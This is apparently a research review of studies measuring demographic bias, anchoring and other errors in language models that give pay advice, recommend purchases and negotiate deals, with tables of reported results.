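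The extra reasons the models gave for minority neighbourhoods mostly did not match what the real lender wrote about the same applicant, which suggests that the models were not simply copying lenders' habits. Agarwal and colleagues also cite evidence that real lenders blame collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable White ones, the reverse of what the models did. A general association in the training text between minority neighbourhoods and poverty would fit these results better, but nobody has traced the decisions to any text. The models did share lenders' tendency to give "other" as a reason more often for applicants of colour.

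Several features of the test probably made the gaps larger than they would be at a bank. The prompts stated the share of minority residents in the neighbourhood, so the models did not have to infer it from an address. The prompts also left out credit scores and savings, which gave the neighbourhood more influence. Real lenders had denied every application, and many were presumably borderline cases, where a small bias matters most. The two neighbourhoods' incomes could also differ slightly, which might explain a small part of the gaps.

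The results are still a warning to lenders who want to run a small model on their own computers. Tuning for finance did not remove the problem, and instructions to be fair did not reliably do so. Large current models could do better or worse, so a lender would have to test one in this way before using it.

### Pay

In screening tests, most recent models slightly favoured women, but pay estimates have tended to favour men. Keita and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral models to estimate a yearly salary for male and female versions of the same 2,484 résumés. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert trained in fairness. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The gap favoured men among Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American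 and White candidates.

The versions differed in descriptive wording as well as in names and pronouns. In the paper's main example, the woman is an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while the man is "technical" and a "technical lead". To separate these influences, the researchers also created mixed versions of 300 résumés, pairing a man's name with the typically female wording or the reverse. GPT-3.5 was no longer available for this test. The table shows how much each change raised the estimate, and asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

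| Model and role | Male name and pronouns | Typically male wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41% | +1.03%* |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47%* | +1.03%* |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33%* | +2.34%* |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19%* | +2.48%* |
| GPT-4o-mini, expert | −0.19% | +1.49%* |
| DeepSeek, expert | +0.45% | +1.51%* |
| Llama, expert | +1.99%* | +1.68%* |
| Mistral, expert | +0.47% | +2.85%* |

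Wording raised the estimate in all eight cases. Names and pronouns had a clear effect in only four, where they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. With GPT-4o-mini, the whole gap came from wording.

The effect of the name is clearly group bias, because nothing else about the candidate changed. The effect of the wording is harder to interpret. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more than a people manager, so a model could respond to these phrases without associating them with gender. But if referees and applicants tend to describe women as understanding and men as technical, that response will still lower women's pay.

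Differences between racial groups were less consistent. Asian versions received the highest estimates on average, while White and Native American versions received the lowest. The models often failed to recognise the last two groups from the cues, so the order may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signalled any minority background.

The older models that Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo tested showed the same split between hiring and pay. An employer that used one agent to shortlist candidates and set their pay could therefore pass an audit of its shortlists and still underpay women. A 2% gap on an $80,000 salary is $1,600 a year, and later percentage raises would preserve the 2% gap.

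The broadest evidence for newer models comes from India. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with 39,150 prompts. In these prompts, technology workers and graduates asked what salary or raise to expect, what counter-offer to make to an employer, or what to charge for freelance work such as building a website. Each prompt named one of 87 identities, covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural home. In some of the freelance prompts, the identity was the customer's, which directly tests whether a model would quote different people different prices.

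Answers to otherwise identical prompts differed by 20.2% on average. Averages by model ranged from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, from an Indian company. Whether a person lived in a city or a village made the largest difference for most models, and disability was usually among the next largest.

These figures look much worse than the 1% to 3% in Keita and colleagues' study, but they measure something else. Nair and colleagues divided the difference between two answers by their average and ignored its direction:

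gap = |answer 1 − answer 2| ÷ average of the two answers × 100%

If a model suggests 1.0 million rupees to a Hindu and 1.2 million to a Muslim in one prompt, and the reverse in the next, the gap is 18% both times, although neither group is favored overall. The measure also exaggerates differences in raises, which the prompts expressed as percentages. If a model suggests an 8% raise to one person and a 10% raise to another on the same salary, the gap is 22%, but their new salaries differ by less than 2%. Raises made up more than a third of the prompts, and for most models they produced the largest gaps.

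The researchers measured how consistently each model ranked the same identities high or low from one prompt to the next, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order every time). Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, a common mix of Hindi and English. DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B had the largest gaps but the lowest scores, which means much of their variation was erratic. Every model's answers still showed some consistent order in statistical tests.

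The favoured groups differed by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher figures to Jains and lower ones to Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated religions almost alike. Kimi K2.5 gave men lower figures than other genders. Erratic advice can lose users money whatever their group, but advice that consistently favours some groups does more damage to the others, because their members' losses don't cancel out.

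The prompts stated each person's identity, which few people do when they ask about pay. This may be why the results differ so much from those of Roy and colleagues, who signalled caste only through surnames on résumés and found no significant bias.

### Goods, rides and insurance

Sellers have charged different prices in different places, and some of these differences followed racial lines. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, an American tutoring company, quoted between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online course, depending on the customer's postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to get a higher price. The company priced by area, which acted as a proxy for race, like the proxy in the loan example, but without any sophisticated AI.

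Ride-hailing fares and car insurance premiums show similar patterns. In 2021, Pandey and Caliskan analysed about 100 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago and found that fares tended to be higher in neighbourhoods with larger non-White populations. Fares also depend on local supply and demand, so the comparison can't show that riders who cost the same to drive paid different amounts. In 2017, ProPublica and Consumer Reports compared car insurance premiums with insurers' payouts in four states. Some large insurers charged up to 30% more in minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. That comes closer to breaching Strack and Yang's condition because the areas had similar costs, although insurers disputed the method.

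All three cases concern prices that depend on a place. There is better evidence that sellers can set prices using an individual's personal data than that this practice harms particular groups. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings on what it calls surveillance pricing. According to *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), which cites the findings, the signals available to sellers include location, demographics, browsing history and mouse movements. The commission studied companies that supply pricing tools, so its findings show what sellers can do but not how often minority customers end up paying more.

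Public fears about AI pricing have sometimes gone beyond the evidence. In 2025 Delta Air Lines told investors that it planned to use AI in setting a fifth of its domestic fares, and American senators worried that it would charge each passenger the most that person would pay. Delta replied that it did not use personal data to set individual prices. An airline can use AI to predict demand for a flight and still show every customer the same fare.

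Language models can set a price for each customer, though not very well. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) put 11 models in charge of a simulated merchant with 24 regular customers. The models had to learn each customer's tastes from past sales and make a separate offer every round. The best one earned less than a third of the profit possible with perfect knowledge. The customers had no race, gender or income, so the experiment could not show which groups would pay more. But an agent that learns what each customer will accept could reproduce the pattern in the loan example.

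A customer's own agent can also lead them to pay more, even when sellers charge everyone the same. Priyanshu and colleagues tested 13 models as personal shoppers for flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Each model read an invented user's profile or emails, then chose from 200 options with fixed prices. The users all had the same name and made the same requests, but differed in wealth, work, health, recent life events and neighbourhood.

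Eight models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for a flight and $284 a month for insurance. The models seem to have treated signs of wealth as a reason to spend more. Hiding the financial information removed most of the gap, but hiding other details, such as the user's job, often left it unchanged or made it larger.

Recommending more expensive flights to wealthier users can be good service, since a rich traveller may prefer business class and a poor one may be glad to see cheap fares first. It is harder to defend when the user has asked for the cheapest flight. Given that request, the flights Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

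Wealthier users paid more here, so the harm does not fall mainly on disadvantaged groups, though cheaper recommendations can hurt poorer users too. In insurance, the models tended to offer wealthier people more comprehensive cover with lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does). A poorer user might save on the monthly premium and then face a larger bill after an illness. Wealth also differs between racial groups in the United States, so an agent with no information about a user's race could still steer Black and White users towards different plans. The experiment did not vary race and used invented people, so the size of that difference among real customers is unknown.

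## Does an AI negotiator get different terms for different people?

Language models, including some released in 2026, advise men to ask for higher salaries than women with the same record. There is less evidence that AI agents bargain harder against some groups than others, and it comes from older models. Hardly any of this research covers live contracts.

### How car dealers treated different buyers

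Americans usually haggle over the price of a new car and rarely learn what other buyers paid, so dealers can easily treat customers differently. Ayres and Siegelman (1995), in *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car*, tested whether they do, using 306 visits to 153 dealerships around Chicago. Two testers visited each dealership, usually within a few days of each other. One was always a White man, and the other was a White woman, a Black woman or a Black man.

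The testers were all aged 28 to 32, had similar education, dressed alike and arrived in similar rented cars. They also bargained from a script. After the dealer's first offer, the tester waited five minutes and then offered the researchers' estimate of the dealer's cost for the car. Later offers followed a fixed rule, such as splitting the difference. Under that rule, if the tester had offered $10,000 and the dealer asked for $12,000, the tester's next offer was $11,000. A test ended when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to keep bargaining, and no tester bought a car.

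| Tester | Dealer's average profit at first offer | At final offer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | $1,019 | $564 | 45% |
| White women | $1,127 | $657 | 42% |
| Black women | $1,337 | $975 | 27% |
| Black men | $1,954 | $1,665 | 15% |

On this measure of profit, dealers' final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men than for White men, and about $410 higher for Black women. The $92 gap for White women could be due to chance. Dealers gave Black men the highest first offers and then the smallest reductions, so haggling widened the gap, although the differences in reductions were not statistically significant on their own. Comparing the two visits to each dealership gives similar gaps of $1,061 for Black men and $405 for Black women.

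Only five of the 38 testers were Black men, so something about those five could have affected the result. But most of the gap was present in the first offer, before they had bargained.

Ayres and Siegelman found some support for two explanations. Some dealers may have been hostile to Black customers or women, and others may have been guessing how much each customer would pay. A dealer who guesses this way might quote high prices to every Black customer even if most would refuse, as long as enough accepted a large markup.

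The prices people are quoted can also differ from the prices they pay. In 1996, the economist Goldberg analysed a survey of American household spending and found no statistically significant difference between the average prices that White and minority buyers paid for new cars. Real buyers can leave after a bad quote and try another dealer, which may explain part of the contrast with quoted prices.

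### Three routes to an unequal deal

An AI agent can react to the identity of the person on the other side, as the dealers did. It can also serve its own principals differently, for instance by advising a woman to ask for less than it would advise a man to ask for. Or it can carry out instructions that already reflect the principal's habits, such as a dislike of haggling.

Training data can affect how an agent treats the other side and how it advises the party it represents, because both depend on what the model has learned to associate with different kinds of people. The agent's instructions also reflect the habits of whoever wrote them, and those habits would affect the deal even if the model had no biases of its own.

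### Reacting to the other side

Older models changed their advice depending on the name of the person the user was dealing with. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) asked GPT-4 for advice on tasks such as buying a bicycle, car or house from a named person, or making a first salary offer to a named employee. They ran each of 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names that Americans strongly associate with a particular race and gender, for 168,000 answers in total.

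In most situations, names associated with White men led to the best outcomes for the person named, and names associated with Black women led to the worst. A buyer who followed the model's advice would tend to offer less for the same car if the seller had a Black woman's name. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, showed similar patterns.

The gap depended on the other information given to the model. Details about the item, such as a car's make, model and year, had mixed effects and sometimes widened the gap. Adding an estimate of the item's value removed the gap in most situations.

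Human sellers can react similarly. In *Repairing the Damage* (Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, 2013), callers asked car repair shops for quotes. Shops quoted women more than men when callers seemed not to know the market price, but not when callers mentioned a price they expected to pay. (Shops also quoted more to callers who expected a higher price, so the number has to be sensible.) An agent that works from a price list therefore probably has less room to treat people differently than one that has to guess what something is worth.

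Salinas and colleagues tested single pieces of advice, while *Evaluating Fairness in LLM Negotiator Agents via Economic Games Using Multi-Agent Systems* (Khaki and Choi, 2026) tested whole negotiations between agents. GPT-4 Turbo played both buyer and seller, as men and women who were White, Black, Asian or Latino. Players who knew the other player's race and gender made more profit than players in games that hid this information. Giving the buyer an additional persona, meant to improve its bargaining, reduced the biases.

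The higher profits suggest that GPT-4 Turbo used the identity information. They don't alone show which groups lost by it, because a seller could use such information to get slightly more out of everyone. The model also played all the characters, so if a Latina buyer paid more, the seller might have pushed her harder, or the model might have played her as someone who gives in sooner. A real Latina customer would face only the seller's behaviour.

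Although the paper is recent, its experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, which came out in 2023. Current models may not favour the same groups. In the hiring audit by Gao, Jiang and Yan, for example, most models released since 2024 favoured women. Someone would have to rerun the bargaining game to know whether current models also bargain differently with men and women.

Hiding a buyer's name may not be enough to prevent different treatment. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), a language model shopped for a consumer using a written profile of the consumer's preferences and identity. A seller could estimate from the conversation alone how much the consumer was willing to pay, and the estimates rose almost dollar for dollar with the true amounts.

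The seller learned about willingness to pay, not race or gender. But willingness to pay can differ between groups, as it did between the northern and southern borrowers in the earlier loan example. A buyer's own agent could therefore reveal the information a seller needs to charge one group more.

### Advising men and women

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) asked four models from 2024 what salary a job applicant should request as an opening offer. The applicant wanted a junior or senior specialist post in Denver, in one of five fields such as law or medicine. The prompts identified the applicant by sex, ethnicity or migration status, and the researchers collected 30 answers to each prompt.

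The researchers compared 400 pairs of applicants who differed only in that description, and found statistically significant differences in suggested salary in 111. Chance would produce about 20 at the usual threshold. Some of the suggested salaries were substantially lower for women than for men, and some were lower for people of colour and Hispanic applicants. The models tended to suggest higher salaries to people who called themselves expatriates, and mostly lower ones to refugees.

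A more conventional test would have missed the models' tendency to advise women to ask for less money. When the researchers had the models answer multiple-choice exam questions in the role of a man, a woman or a member of another group, only two of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. When the models graded a user's answers, all the significant differences between men and women favoured women, even when the answers were wrong, which is the opposite of the bias in the negotiation advice.

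Users may get different advice without mentioning their sex. Sorokovikova and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI announced a feature that lets ChatGPT personalise its answers using information it already has about the user.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 86,000 queries about job negotiations. The first 6,000 were open-ended requests for advice, modelled on what professionals had typed into a negotiation-coaching tool during executive courses. Each request stated the candidate's gender, age (35 or 45) and job (marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant). The recommended salary was $2,408 higher for men on average, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of age and job.

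For the other 80,000 queries, Born and colleagues signalled gender only through first names and pronouns, and divided the queries equally among Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They registered their hypotheses in advance. All four models recommended higher targets for men. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ($15,915) and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B ($1,594). The average gap was $5,820, but they put little weight on it because the models differed so much.

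The models also gave men a wider salary range to negotiate within. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranges spanned $60,596 on average for men and $53,704 for women. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were $57,618 and $55,093.

Besides salary, the open-ended answers mentioned standard benefits such as health insurance about equally often for both sexes, but 80% of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. In the larger test, each model ranked the same 25 negotiable terms by priority. Ten ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men, and only wellness programmes showed no clear difference. The table lists the largest gaps.

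| Term | Ranked higher for | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | Women | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | Women | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | Women | 1.61 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | Women | 1.48 |
| Stock options or equity | Men | 1.64 |
| Relocation assistance | Men | 1.59 |
| Severance package | Men | 1.37 |
| Technology and equipment | Men | 1.33 |
| Salary increases | Men | 1.33 |

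Born and colleagues report the men's ratios as numbers below 1. The table inverts them so that a larger number always means a larger gap. If a term had a 50% chance of ranking high for one sex, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean a chance of about 70% for the other, and a ratio of 1.33 would mean about 57%.

These differences closely matched the stereotype of men as breadwinners and women as caregivers. Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with the traditional role of a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people linked a term to caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.71, where 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. The pattern appeared in all four models.

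The models might just be predicting what men and women tend to want. If women on average value flexible hours more than men do, an adviser who knows nothing else about a client could reasonably start from that assumption. Born and colleagues reply that applying a group's average to someone who has not stated any preference is still discrimination. They also point out that preferences depend on circumstances, and cite research in which the differences between men and women shrank once people saw clearly what family-friendly terms would cost them in long-term pay.

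Preferences explain the rankings better than they explain the salary targets. A woman who wants flexible hours does not usually want less money for the same job. A model might assume that she would accept lower pay in exchange for flexible hours, but the prompts included no instruction to make that trade.

Users would find this hard to notice. Parental leave and stock options are both reasonable requests, and a woman can't see the list that a man with her record would have received. An employer can at least compare the terms it has offered to men and women.

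If these gaps reached people's actual pay, equal percentage raises would enlarge them in dollars. With a raise of 3% a year, a starting gap G becomes:

gap after ten raises = G × 1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.344 × G

total lost over the first ten years = G × (1.03¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 11.46 × G

Llama's gap of $1,594 would grow to about $2,142 a year, and the woman would earn about $18,300 less over the first ten years. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap of $15,915 would grow to about $21,400 a year, and she would earn about $182,000 less over the same period. These totals leave out tax, interest and changes of job.

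Nobody has tested whether these gaps affect people's pay. Born and colleagues studied the advice but not how candidates used it or what employers agreed to. A candidate might ignore the suggestion, and an employer with a fixed salary scale might pay the same whatever she asked for. Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that expectations before a negotiation influence its outcome, so some effect on pay is plausible, but it is probably smaller than the gap in the advice.

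The experiment also does not show where the bias comes from. Pretraining text, post-training or the way a model samples its answers could each contribute, and Born and colleagues could not separate them. The match with public stereotypes makes human text a likely source. The experiment used stereotypically White names and American jobs, so the results may not hold for other groups or countries.

### Habits that pass through instructions

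In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested whether personal differences in bargaining disappear when everyone can delegate to the same AI model. They asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000, and the seller could trade this one in for $18,000, so a deal between those prices split $4,000 between them. At a price of $19,000, for example, the buyer would gain $3,000 and the seller $1,000. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

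Each participant wrote separate instructions for a buyer agent and a seller agent, and earned a larger bonus if the agents gained more. They could run unlimited practice negotiations before submitting their instructions. Everyone had the same goal and facts, so personal taste in cars or prices should not have affected the results.

The outcomes still varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and the wording of the instructions, represented as embeddings, explained about 63%. Switching to better models made little difference.

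The agents had no information about the people they represented, yet those people's gender and personality still helped predict how well their agents did. *Agentic Interactions* reports that some of these patterns were the reverse of those in human bargaining. One possible reason is that writing a plan in advance takes different skills from holding firm in conversation, so people who do badly at one may do well at the other. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency" and suggest it could become a new source of inequality.

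Bias in the model could also have played a part. Hofmann and colleagues found that dialect can reveal a writer's group and change a model's decisions without any mention of race. An agent might also have followed instructions differently if their style suggested a woman had written them. The experiment measured the combined effect of what people wrote and how the model responded to it.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* also finds that instructions matter a great deal. In its simulated negotiations, how patient the prompt told an agent to be accounted for 90% of the variation that the researchers could explain in how the two sides divided the gains. Principals can choose how patient to make their agents, so one who hates to wait could lose money by asking the agent to settle quickly, even if waiting would cost nothing.

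Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had different results. For a week, Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, and in the version that counted they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Sellers who had asked their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named. After adjusting for those prices, *Project Deal* found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Buyers who gave such instructions didn't pay less either.

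The choice of model mattered more. In two of the parallel runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The participants did not notice, rating Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant a perfectly fair deal. If richer people can afford better agents, poorer people could get worse terms without knowing it, even if the models have no bias.

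Anthropic acknowledges that its results are in tension with the used-car experiment. The mismatch may come partly from how people gave their instructions. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote their own, whereas Anthropic's employees talked to Claude for less than ten minutes and the company prepared the prompts from those interviews, which may have reduced differences in how well people write. Anthropic's sample was also small, the goods were mostly cheap, and the buyers and sellers were colleagues.

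In both experiments, a person's habits could still affect the deal, because even at Anthropic the seller set the asking price. An AI adviser could influence that number. If a woman accepts the lower salary target that a chatbot suggests and has an agent negotiate with it, her contract could reflect the chatbot's bias even though the agent treats her exactly like anyone else. Neither experiment tested this, and Anthropic did not report its results by gender or race.

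### Clauses other than price

A lease or supply contract also settles who pays for repairs, when either side can leave and who bears the loss if something goes wrong. Born and colleagues' rankings show that models can prioritize such terms differently for men and women. In *Artificial Incompetence?*, Snell (2025) compared the wording of individual clauses across types of client but did not test race or gender.

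Snell asked GPT-4 Turbo to advise a client on 30 standard provisions of a commercial property lease. For each provision, the model gave a number from 0 (accept the wording) to 100 (renegotiate it). Snell averaged the five most likely answers, weighted by their probabilities. When the client was an individual, for instance, the model had a 79% chance of answering 25 about the clause that describes the premises, an 11% chance of answering 50 and a 7% chance of answering 75. With two rarer answers included, the average was 31.7.

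The model recommended renegotiation more strongly to organisations than to individuals, by an average of 4.0 points for small companies, 3.0 for large ones and 3.7 for nonprofits. Most provisions differed little, but a few differed a lot. One provision scored 39 points higher for a small company than for an individual, which accounts for about a third of the average difference for small companies.

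The model may have assumed that an individual has less power to demand changes, which is often true. That could be a reason to ask for only the most important changes, but it doesn't make a bad clause more acceptable, and an individual may be less able than a company to absorb the cost of one. Snell did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, and she used one old model, one lease and one form of prompt. Her results are therefore weak evidence of how current models would perform, but they are a reason to test those models on more contracts.

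Research with real people on both sides is even scarcer. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of people negotiated, and some of those who reached an initial agreement then received a proposal written by a language model. Men accepted it 93.0% of the time (66 of 71) and women 91.8% (67 of 73). With so few refusals, the study could easily have missed a difference in acceptance rates. Similar rates also don't show that men and women were offered equally good terms, because women might accept a worse proposal as readily as men accept a better one.

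The agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers and haggle on Xianyu make real deals, but the accounts described earlier do not compare terms by the identity of the other party. To compare terms across suppliers, a researcher would first have to decide whose identity counts, such as the owner's or that of the employee who types the replies. Comparing terms across buyers on Xianyu would be simpler. FishBargain's pricing formula does not use the buyer's name, but the language model that chooses whether to accept, refuse or counter could treat buyers differently. A tester could check by sending the agent the same scripted offers under different names, much as Ayres and Siegelman did with car dealers.

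## Which human errors of judgement do pricing and negotiating agents repeat?

Anchoring, the pull of the first number mentioned, is the human error that negotiating agents repeat most consistently. Their other mistakes often look less human. Some agents sell a house at their own minimum price, and at least one avoids products that are running out, although scarcity usually attracts human shoppers. These errors make a deal worse for one of the parties, whatever group the people involved belong to.

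### A high opening price

*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested anchoring by having language models haggle with each other over 161 items from an online marketplace. Each agent had a target price. The instructions mentioned no tactics in the first condition, told the seller to open above its target in the second, and also warned the buyer about this in the third.

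One item was an apartment, with a target price of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer. GPT-4o played the seller every time.

| Buyer | Instructions | Opening price | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No tactics | $2,550 | $2,150 |
| GPT-4o | Seller opens high | $2,750 | $2,450 |
| GPT-4o | Seller opens high, buyer warned | $2,850 | $2,400 |
| o1 | Seller opens high, buyer warned | $2,850 | $1,950 |

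From the first row to the second, the opening price rose by $200 and the final price by $300. The warned GPT-4o buyer still paid $250 more than the buyer in the first row.

To compare prices for an apartment and a stool, the researchers converted them to a common scale. They gave the buyer a notional maximum, 30% of the way down from the seller's target price to the buyer's, which is $2,244 here. The agents did not know this figure.

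buyer's utility = (maximum − price) ÷ (maximum − buyer's target)

A price of $2,150 gives the buyer a utility of 94 ÷ 714, or 0.13, and a price of $2,450 gives −0.29. Over 322 negotiations per condition, the high opening offer lowered the buyer's average utility for all four ordinary models in the test. GPT-4o's average fell from −0.04 to −0.41, a drop that would equal about $260 on the apartment. A warning recovered between a sixth (GPT-4o) and half (Qwen2.5) of the loss.

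Paying more after a high opening isn't always a mistake. A seller who asks for more may be less willing to accept a low price, and a sensible buyer would take that into account. The instruction to open high may also have made the seller tougher for the rest of the conversation. The buyers whose instructions said that the opening was a tactic therefore provide better evidence of anchoring.

A principal might not learn about the loss from the agent. The researchers had each agent fill in a satisfaction questionnaire. In 32 of the 50 GPT-4o negotiations they examined closely, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening offer, even though it had paid more. They suggest the buyer treated the seller's concessions as a success.

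In the last row of the table, o1, which reasons in writing before it replies, paid $450 less than GPT-4o after the same opening. The averages show how much of such savings comes from resisting the anchor.

| Buyer | Utility with no tactics | Loss from high opening, unwarned | Loss from high opening, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
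| Qwen2.5 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, o1 lost as much to the seller's high opening offer as GPT-4o did. About two thirds of o1's advantage over GPT-4o in the warned condition was already there when the seller used no tactics, because o1 is a tougher buyer. QwQ, which is built on Qwen2.5, resisted the high opening offer better than Qwen2.5 did, both with and without a warning.

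### Do newer models still anchor?

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Illusion of Rationality* that the better reasoning of newer models had not removed anchoring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both sides of 100 sales. The seller's cost varied at random between 20 and 40 units of money, and the buyer's valuation between 60 and 80. The rank correlation between the opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, out of a maximum of 1.

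These correlations may exaggerate the effect, because the researchers first converted each price to a position between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every deal closed at 48. With a cost of 20 and a valuation of 60, the two positions are 0.75 and 0.70. With a cost of 40 and a valuation of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.20. Over many games the correlation would be almost perfect, even though the opening price never changed and so couldn't have caused any differences between deals. The real openings did cluster on 50 and other multiples of five, largely regardless of the seller's cost. This is also a pricing error, since a seller with a cost of 22 and one with a cost of 38 should rarely ask for the same amount.

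*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) fixed the seller's opening price at either 550 or 520 and used GPT and Gemini models as buyers. The higher opening generally led to a higher final price. When the buyer made the first offer, final prices were lower than with either seller opening.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning more directly. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answer at once, using 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six cognitive biases. The reasoning models were no less biased, and bias did not reliably fall as a model reasoned for longer. However, GPT-5.1 wrote only about 118 tokens of reasoning per answer and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 620 at most, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of long deliberation. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt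 before answering reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but five scenarios are too few to rule out chance.

An opening price can also influence a deal more than the priorities of the people the agents represent. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) at Salesforce had Qwen3-235B play both the buyer and the seller of a car. The agents negotiated ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty, and each side was randomly assigned how much it cared about each term. In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price had little to do with how much either side cared about price, but it closely followed the first price proposed. The opening prices were not random, so the finding about them is less secure than the finding about priorities. The experiments were repeated with DeepSeek-R1.

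The agents also missed good trades. A seller who cares about price but not about the interior should give the buyer the interior they want and ask for more money. When the two sides wanted different options, such as the model or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. But sellers who gave way on the model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't; the average difference was less than $1,000.

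Telling the seller what the buyer wanted lowered the seller's average result from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. In their written reasoning, informed agents usually identified the other side's priorities correctly, but the sellers then used this knowledge to please the buyer. Requiring both agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20%.

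### Comparing agents with rational bargainers

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares agents' behaviour with what perfectly rational players would do in the same game. In the game, a shop buys stock from a supplier for $30 or more a unit and resells it for $60. The shop knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), but the supplier doesn't. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

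The prompt gives each side a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains after a round of delay. A profit of $1,000 agreed in the second round counts as $900 for a side with a factor of 0.9, and as $400 for a side with a factor of 0.4. The patient side can therefore hold out for better terms.

A simpler version of the game, in which both sides know the demand, shows how a rational split follows from this. The side that opens should offer the other just enough to match what it could get by refusing and making the next offer itself. Applying this rule to both sides gives:

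opener's share = (1 − other side's factor) ÷ (1 − own factor × other side's factor)

If the buyer's factor is 0.4 and the seller's is 0.9, a buyer who makes the first offer should get 0.1 ÷ 0.64, or about 16% of the gains. If the seller makes the first offer, the buyer should get about 6%. The study's full benchmark also accounts for what the supplier can learn about demand from the shop's offers, and gives the buyer 13% on average.

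In the experiment, buyers with these factors got 40% of the gains. When the factors were reversed, buyers got 71%, compared with 91% in the benchmark. In both cases, the agents divided the gains more evenly than rational players would. They reached a deal 98.9% of the time, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark.

Weaker models also made plain mistakes. In 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money on average, against its instructions. None of the three flagship models did this when negotiating with a copy of itself.

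How the gains were split depended heavily on the provider. The table shows the buyer's share when each model negotiated with itself.

| Provider | Flagship | Middle tier | Lowest tier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 38% | GPT-5-mini: 42% | GPT-4o-mini: 40% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 54% | Gemini 3 Flash: 51% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 44% | 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max: 91% | Qwen3-32B: 67% | Qwen2.5-14B: 53% | 70% |

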